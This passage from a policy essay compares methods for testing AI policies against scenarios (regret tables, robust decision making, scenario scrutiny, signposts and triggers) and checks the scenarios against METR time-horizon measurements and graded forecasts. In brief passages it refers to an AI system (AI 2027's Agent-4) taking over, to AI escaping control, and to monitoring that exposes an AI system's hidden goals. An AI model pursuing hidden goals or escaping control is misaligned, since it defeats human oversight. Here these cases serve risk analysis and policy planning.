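| A scores 100 in a takeoff, not 60 | From 20% to 27% | A |

Concentrating on takeoff is right if takeoff is very likely, or if a mixed policy would give up most of the protection. Some protection works only when it is complete. If a government secures half of its country's AI data centres, a thief can steal a model from the other half. But a partial effort can sometimes work well, since a small team of testers might catch most of the dangerous systems that a large one would. Officials who disagree about how much to spend on takeoff may disagree about how much protection a partial effort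 gives, and they can investigate that without forecasting when takeoff will come.

Another weakness of regret is that it depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose somebody adds a crash programme that scores 20 with slow progress, 15 with continued progress and 100 in a takeoff. C's largest regret rises from 15 to 55, because the best possible score in a takeoff is now 100. A's largest regret rises only to 40 and is now the smallest of any policy's, although the scores for A and C haven't changed. Before relying on regret, officials should check that they could carry out every policy on the list.

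### Running thousands of futures

Three scenarios leave out most of what could happen. Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues set out in 2003, uses a computer to test policies in hundreds or thousands of futures.

Robust decision making grew out of an argument at RAND about models that nobody fully trusted. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and Britain sent a fleet on a two-month voyage to take them back. Everyone knew each side's forces, so sceptics at RAND challenged its combat modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what use such insight could be. In robust decision making, a model that can't predict a war might still be useful for showing which mix of ships would do tolerably well under many assumptions about the enemy.

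RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes the method as a loop. People first agree on their aims, the policies they could adopt and what they are unsure about. A computer model then calculates how each policy would perform in each of many plausible futures. Analysts search the results for groups of futures in which a policy does badly. Decision-makers can then amend the policy and run the model again, or decide that further protection would cost too much.

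The search for those groups is called scenario discovery. Bryant's *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* presents software for it, and Bryant later refined the method with Robert Lempert. One common algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice from the edge of one factor's range. It chooses slices that contain few failures, so the policy fails in a growing share of the futures that remain.

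Suppose analysts test the retraining programme in 1,000 futures and it fails in 300. The software finds 280 futures in which more than 4 percent of workers lose their jobs within a year and new courses take more than 18 months to set up. The programme fails in 240 of these, or 86 percent, and those 240 make up 80 percent of all its failures. Adding a third condition might raise the 86 percent figure, but it would usually lower the 80 percent figure and make the result harder to explain.

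The analysts can now write a scenario about a year of heavy job losses in which the courses arrive too late. The British office wrote its scenarios first and then invited departments to test policies against them. In scenario discovery, analysts instead base the scenarios on a particular policy's weaknesses, so every scenario matters to the decision. The ministry can also ask forecasters how likely such a year is, which is easier to estimate than the chance of a takeoff. It may be able to remove the danger without a forecast, by designing the courses in advance.

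In an early use of this method, David Robalino and Robert Lempert in 2000 compared a carbon tax with a policy that combined the tax with subsidies for cleaner technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs and produced 1,611 futures. All of these fitted economic history since 1950, but their later emissions differed by up to a factor of ten. The tax alone did best if climate damage was low and new technology spread easily. Otherwise the combination did better, and it was rarely far behind when the tax alone was best. A government could therefore choose the combination without first determining how bad climate change would be. The researchers then had a computer search for futures that contradicted their conclusion, and it found none.

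For AI, the method is still mostly a proposal. *Rebooting AI Governance*, posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests using this family of methods to choose AI policies. Sarma and colleagues say similar techniques could supplement current AI forecasting, particularly for studying how AI spreads through the economy.

The main obstacle is the lack of a good model. Robalino and Lempert could discard any future that didn't match 50 years of data on growth and energy use, but, as Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody has a tested model that connects AI's capabilities to changes in society. Running an untested model 10,000 times explores the consequences of its assumptions, but any mistake in how the model works affects every run. A narrower study may be practical. Analysts could run Tom Davidson's takeoff model with thousands of different inputs and look for the conditions under which a limit on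 computing power would delay takeoff by less than a year. That would help a government decide on the limit, but it wouldn't cover job losses or war.

### Writing a story in which the policy works

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) sets out a simpler test, called scenario scrutiny, that needs no model. Anyone proposing a policy should be able to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The test checks whether a plan makes sense in even one future, whereas ordinary stress-testing explores how a policy fares in several. The project later applied scenario scrutiny to its own plan in *AI 2040*.

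The post's main example is a law that makes AI developers pay for any harm their systems cause, even if they were not careless. Suppose Congress passes it in 2026, and events then follow *AI 2027* until OpenBrain has to choose between keeping Agent-4 and giving up its lead to China. If Agent-4 takes over, there may be no court to hear a lawsuit, so the risk of being sued hardly affects OpenBrain's choice.

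The AI Futures Project allows that liability laws might have stopped some risky product releases earlier in the story. They would also matter more if the main danger were criminals misusing AI, since courts would still be there to make the developer pay. The project's criticism is aimed at people who expect a race and a loss of control but recommend liability anyway. Supporters can reply that liability is only one part of a larger plan. The project suggests that they then describe a future in which it makes a difference, and ask how likely that future is and how far they had to bend the story to reach it.

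The British scenarios offer such futures. In Slow Burn, firms give AI little autonomy partly because they worry about legal liability, so the law would have a strong effect. In Transformation Economy, firms accept the legal risks because faster rivals are taking their business, so penalties would have to be higher. A legislator who tested the law only against *AI 2027* might drop a measure that would help in both British scenarios. *AI 2027* itself warns against relying too much on one story and says policies should also work in many other plausible worlds.

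Writing the story can expose other flaws. Plans to beat China to AGI often don't cover what happens after the United States wins. The writer Gwern asked what the country would do with a lead of perhaps a year: sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China the technology, or simply enjoy the economic growth. Plans to retrain workers may depend on AI creating jobs for people, as earlier machines did, but AGI could do many of the new jobs too.

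The project found a flaw in its own work while drafting a scenario. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had AI that could outperform the best programmers, but realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. It added an earlier crash programme to develop that technology, and changed its policy priorities as a result.

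The post recommends asking at every step whether each actor has already done everything that would serve its interests. Countries that sign a treaty, for instance, will probably look for ways around it. One reader objected that national leaders often act out of pride or on a whim, so a story in which everyone behaves rationally could mislead. The post acknowledges that people don't always follow their interests, but says the writer should explain why when they don't. That is reasonable, but the writer can still invent whatever explanation makes the plan work.

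A policy can pass this test and still be bad. The project compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client should reject a builder without one, but a blueprint alone is not enough to win the contract.

### Starting with the hardest case

In *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise officials to start with the most difficult scenarios if they don't have time to test every policy in all of them. Their report for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, follows a March 2025 workshop where about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives considered how AI might develop by 2030.

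The workshop's organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three options for the number of leading developers into 30 possible scenarios. They chose five, favouring extreme ones because those were more challenging and planners usually neglected them. Three of the five involve AI far more capable than people by 2030. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to prepare for the full range of scenarios, but to start immediately on the most challenging. They argue that it would be irresponsible to have no plan for AGI or superintelligence, even if there were only a 5 percent chance of it arriving within five years.

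With the invented scores, B has the best average at a 5 percent chance of takeoff, which seems to contradict Cass-Beggs and da Mota. But a scale from 0 to 100 limits how badly an outcome can score. If officials score an unprepared takeoff at −1,000 instead of 5, C overtakes B once the chance of takeoff reaches about 1 percent. An unlikely catastrophe can therefore justify a good deal of preparation.

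The same change does not help A, which still overtakes C only at 57 percent. To justify concentrating on takeoff, officials would have to show that A prevents much more of the harm than C does. Showing that the catastrophe would be large is not enough, because both policies offer some protection against it.

Focusing on takeoff would be easier to justify if the resulting tools also worked in easier scenarios, as Sarma and colleagues expect. Officials can check this by asking how the takeoff policy would perform without a takeoff. In the original table, A scores 50 and 45 in the two easier scenarios, well behind B. If it scored 75 and 70 instead, it would beat C in every scenario and overtake B once the probability of takeoff reached about 8 percent. A team that tests AI systems might come close to those scores, but a plan for shutting down data centres in an emergency probably wouldn't.

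The main objection to planning for hard cases is that it distorts priorities, since money and staff that go to speculative dangers are not available for present problems. Sarma and colleagues take this seriously, and advise governments to look first for actions that do reasonably well in many futures instead of choosing the hardest case or the most likely one.

Some of Cass-Beggs and da Mota's recommendations show why the easier scenarios still need attention. For a stall, they recommend encouraging people to adopt AI. For a scenario where AI escapes control, they want governments to prevent anyone from building AGI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. That rule would do little harm in a stall, because nobody could build AGI anyway. It would do the most harm if AGI turned out to be possible, safe and useful, because patients would wait longer for medicines that AGI could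 help discover. Officials would miss that harm if they tested the rule only against the hardest case.

The hardest scenario also differs between departments. A security agency will probably find Take-Off the most difficult British scenario, while a finance ministry could struggle most with Transformation Economy. Both scenarios have severe unemployment, but in Take-Off the economy grows as fast as in the boom after the Second World War, so there is more to tax. In Transformation Economy, falling wages cancel most of the expected growth, much of the profit goes abroad, and welfare spending rises while income tax revenue shrinks. A finance ministry that prepared only for a takeoff might plan more spending than it could fund.

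## Checking scenarios against events and revising them

Stress tests go out of date when the scenarios behind them do, and AI development has already overtaken parts of several sets of scenarios. To notice when this happens, planners in advance choose signposts, which are observable events or measurements that show which scenario is unfolding. A signpost becomes a trigger when somebody has agreed beforehand to take a specific action, such as reopening a budget or rewriting the scenarios, once it reaches a certain level.

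### What makes a signpost useful

A signpost should be specific enough that people who disagree about AI can still agree on whether it has appeared. "AI transforms accounting" is too vague. "One in twenty audit firms lets AI sign off accounts that no person has checked" is much better, provided somebody collects the figure.

A signpost should also be much more likely in one scenario than in the others. Suppose a planner gives a takeoff a 20 percent chance. If a record score on a programming test has a 90 percent chance of appearing when a takeoff is coming and an 80 percent chance when it isn't, seeing one raises the planner's estimate only to 22 percent. If reports from three companies that AI has doubled the pace of their research have a 60 percent chance of appearing when a takeoff is coming and a 5 percent chance when it isn't, seeing them would raise the estimate from 20 percent to 75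 percent.

The longer a response takes, the earlier its signpost has to appear. Suppose a government thinks AI that can complete a year's work, about 2,000 hours, would be dangerous without a new law, and the law would take 18 months to pass. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 32-fold over those 18 months. The government would have to start on the law by the time the time horizon reached about 60 hours.

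Fast and slow paths look much alike at the start, so the earliest signs are often the least useful for distinguishing them. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to follow several imperfect indicators and to update them far more often than once a year if powerful AI could arrive soon. A government can respond to an early, ambiguous sign with cheap steps, such as hiring people to draft the law, and wait for stronger evidence before doing anything expensive.

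### RAND's two triggers

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers. If AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind any scenario in which advanced AI is still a long way off.

By late November 2026, AI was close to the software trigger on tests but seemed further from it in ordinary work. METR published new measurements that month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, AI would be able to finish tasks that take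 a person two working weeks by about March 2027.

Results on real work are less impressive. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's tests. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Critics objected that some of the tasks may be impossible.

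The trigger, as Sarma and colleagues word it, doesn't specify a success rate or who judges the finished project. A government that adopted it would need to specify both, or its officials could argue about whether AI had met the trigger instead of responding.

Published evidence can't settle whether AI has passed the research trigger. METR found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. But nobody can work out how much of the research AI does from how much faster progress has become. AI could write nearly all of a company's code while progress waited for experiments to finish, or it could do a third of the research and choose experiments so well that progress doubled. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation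 of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, which suggests that people still lead it now.

Anthropic also has its own trigger, a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from METR's report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Outsiders could easily have missed this, because a single jump with no lasting change in the rate of progress could explain Anthropic's public models alone. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out that explanation. A government that wants to use the research trigger therefore needs figures from inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues want companies to start collecting them now, in formats they could later share.

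### Measurements against the OECD's paths

On the OECD's stalled path, AI's time horizon for software levels off at 434 minutes, a little over seven hours, and stays there until 2030. METR's estimates passed that level in February 2026, the same month the OECD published the path.

| Model | METR's first estimate | Time horizon | METR's range | Compared with the stalled path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
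| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 0.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 0.7 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 1.7 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | By November 2026 | About 40 hours (a working week) | – | 5.5 times |

The first two rows use METR's revised estimates from January 2026. The increase surprised people who follow these measurements closely. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecasts for software much too conservative.

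The latest figure is also above the OECD's three other paths. All three start from 217 minutes in August 2025. By November 2026, the slowing path reaches about 13 hours, the continuing path 16 hours and the accelerating path 18 hours. Even the accelerating path doesn't reach 40 hours until about May 2027.

The OECD acknowledges that AI progress could still stall next year at a higher level. But a ministry that used the published figure to plan for a stall would be planning for weaker AI than people already have.

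### How far to trust the measurements

If an AI system completes most of METR's longest tasks, METR has few failures from which to estimate the task length at which the system's success rate falls to 50 percent. This is why the range for Opus 4.6 was so wide that its true time horizon could have been below the OECD's 434 minutes.

METR responded by expanding its task set from 170 to 228 in January 2026 and adding much longer, more open-ended tasks in November. The longer tasks should help, but Faisal reports that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

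New tasks also change the results for old models. The January revision that raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214 also cut its estimate for an early version of GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. If a government had set a trigger at 180 minutes, GPT-5 would have reached it in January even though the model hadn't changed. Planners should specify which version of a test a trigger refers to, and compare the old and new versions on the same models before switching.

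*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves were less certain. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size could reduce GPT-6 Astra's time horizon from 40 hours to about 17, close to the OECD's accelerating path.

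The doubling time depends more on which tasks METR includes. When METR changed them in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Equal increases in time horizon may also not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024, when the best models passed through the easier range, may have been less of an achievement than it looked.

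METR's new tasks that require judgement may become better signposts for the automation of research. In one, AI systems design tests that METR could use in its own work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. But according to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 4.5's successor Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". METR has only a few such tasks, so it is hard to predict how fast AI will get better at them.

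### Three years of the British scenarios

The Government Office for Science built its first AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026. Between 2023 and April 2025, the time horizon of leading models rose from about four minutes to two hours, according to METR's revised estimates. The office says the time horizon had reached about 12 hours by February 2026.

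The office kept its critical uncertainties largely unchanged in 2026, though it separated job losses from adoption and moved constraints such as shortages of computing power into the capability uncertainty. It completely rewrote the evidence behind the uncertainties, so its choice of uncertainties had held up much better than the evidence. It also added a scenario called Augmented Growth and merged two earlier scenarios into Take-Off.

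Even in Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028, so AI in 2030 should be well ahead of AI in early 2026. This later slowdown fits the evidence from 2026 better than the OECD's stalled path does, but it leaves officials without a scenario for a stall that begins in 2027.

The office took about three years to replace its first set of scenarios. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a thousandfold in another three years. The office could instead update its evidence whenever AI reaches an agreed trigger, and change the list of uncertainties only when somebody finds an important one missing.

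### How two dated stories have fared

Stories with dates are easier to grade than sets of scenarios. Even so, when Kokotajlo favourably reviewed his 2021 story, *What 2026 looks like*, he gave an overall impression rather than a score. Jan Kulveit bet $800 against $100 that *AI 2027* will not prove as accurate as the 2021 story, which is worthwhile only if the chance that it will is below about 11 percent. Settling the bet will still require someone to judge how accurate each story was.

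In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*, which they had co-written (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They estimated how fast each quantity in the scenario was changing relative to their prediction, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. Overall, progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75 percent.

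Combining the predictions by category gives a score of 58 to 66 percent, while counting each one separately gives an average of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the takeoff that the story places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Without counting AI's help with research, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it even later, because they thought computing power and staff numbers would grow more slowly.

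By November, new evidence had pushed them in the other direction. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimates for Anthropic are right, using AI makes AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The story doesn't reach that level until five months later. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development.

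| Who graded *AI 2027* | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026 | Numerical predictions for 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| The same writers, July 2026 | The same measures with more data | About 75% of the predicted pace |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | How much AI speeds up AI progress | Five months ahead of the story |
| Naam, November 2026 | Length of real tasks AI completes at an 80% success rate | The story's figure is more than 100 times too high |

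These results are compatible if AI can speed up research before it is good at long, messy tasks. A company can use AI to write code while its employees decide what to try next. AI would then have started to speed up research at a lower level of ability than the story assumed, and a government that watched only test scores would have noticed too late. But the estimate of five months relies on METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic.

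A revised forecast is easier to judge if the forecasters list their reasons. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave four reasons why Kokotajlo's median date for one milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone was AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. Three of the reasons involved new data or a new estimate of the trend. The fourth was that Kokotajlo now thought such AI would need a time horizon of one year, rather than three, at an 80 percent success rate. If time horizons doubled steadily every four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

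By August the group considered it a "huge" weakness that nobody knew which time horizon, if any, corresponded to this milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two indicators: how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI companies earn.

### Whether events can count against a set

Events rarely prove a scenario set wrong, because at least one scenario usually fits. If AI had stopped improving in 2026, the OECD could have pointed to its scenario in which progress stalls. The British set is even harder to refute, because more than one of its scenarios could happen at once.

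A set of scenarios fails if events fall outside its whole range. This test is most demanding in the first year or two, before the paths have spread out. For June 2030, the OECD's paths range from 7 hours to about 190 years of full-time work, so almost any result would fit. For November 2026, they range only from 7 to 18 hours, and METR's latest estimate was well above that. Unless the estimate is badly wrong, the OECD's range was too narrow.

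A set of scenarios can also include the right path without helping anyone recognise it, as the OECD's three closely spaced rising paths show. Before publishing a set, planners can calculate the value each signpost would have on each path after a year. If the differences are too small to measure, the planners need other signposts.

The most practical test of scenarios is whether they changed anyone's decision. Officials could write down their plans before reading the scenarios, then compare those plans with what they do afterwards. A changed plan isn't necessarily a better one, but scenarios that never change a plan are of little use, however accurate they are.

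### When scenarios influence events

A scenario is harder to grade if people act on it. Suppose a minister reads the British Take-Off scenario and pays for better monitoring, which then exposes an AI system's hidden goals in time to stop the system. The scenario would then be wrong because the minister acted on it. Writers can make such cases easier to judge by stating in advance which actions would prevent the outcome they describe.

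A scenario can also help to bring about what it describes. *AI 2027* describes a Chinese company only two months behind its American rival, and American officials who believed this might decide that slowing down was too risky. Chinese officials who saw that decision would have a reason to speed up. Sarma and colleagues list the influence of forecasts on events as a limitation of current methods.

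Publishing measurements can have similar effects. Anthropic cut parts of METR's report to avoid helping competitors, but according to Mowshowitz, even the published part led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. He also urged Congress to subpoena the company, as Kelsey Piper had suggested. One report could therefore lead rival companies to hurry and legislators to intervene. A government could keep its most sensitive scenarios and measurements private, but then outsiders could not find the mistakes in them.
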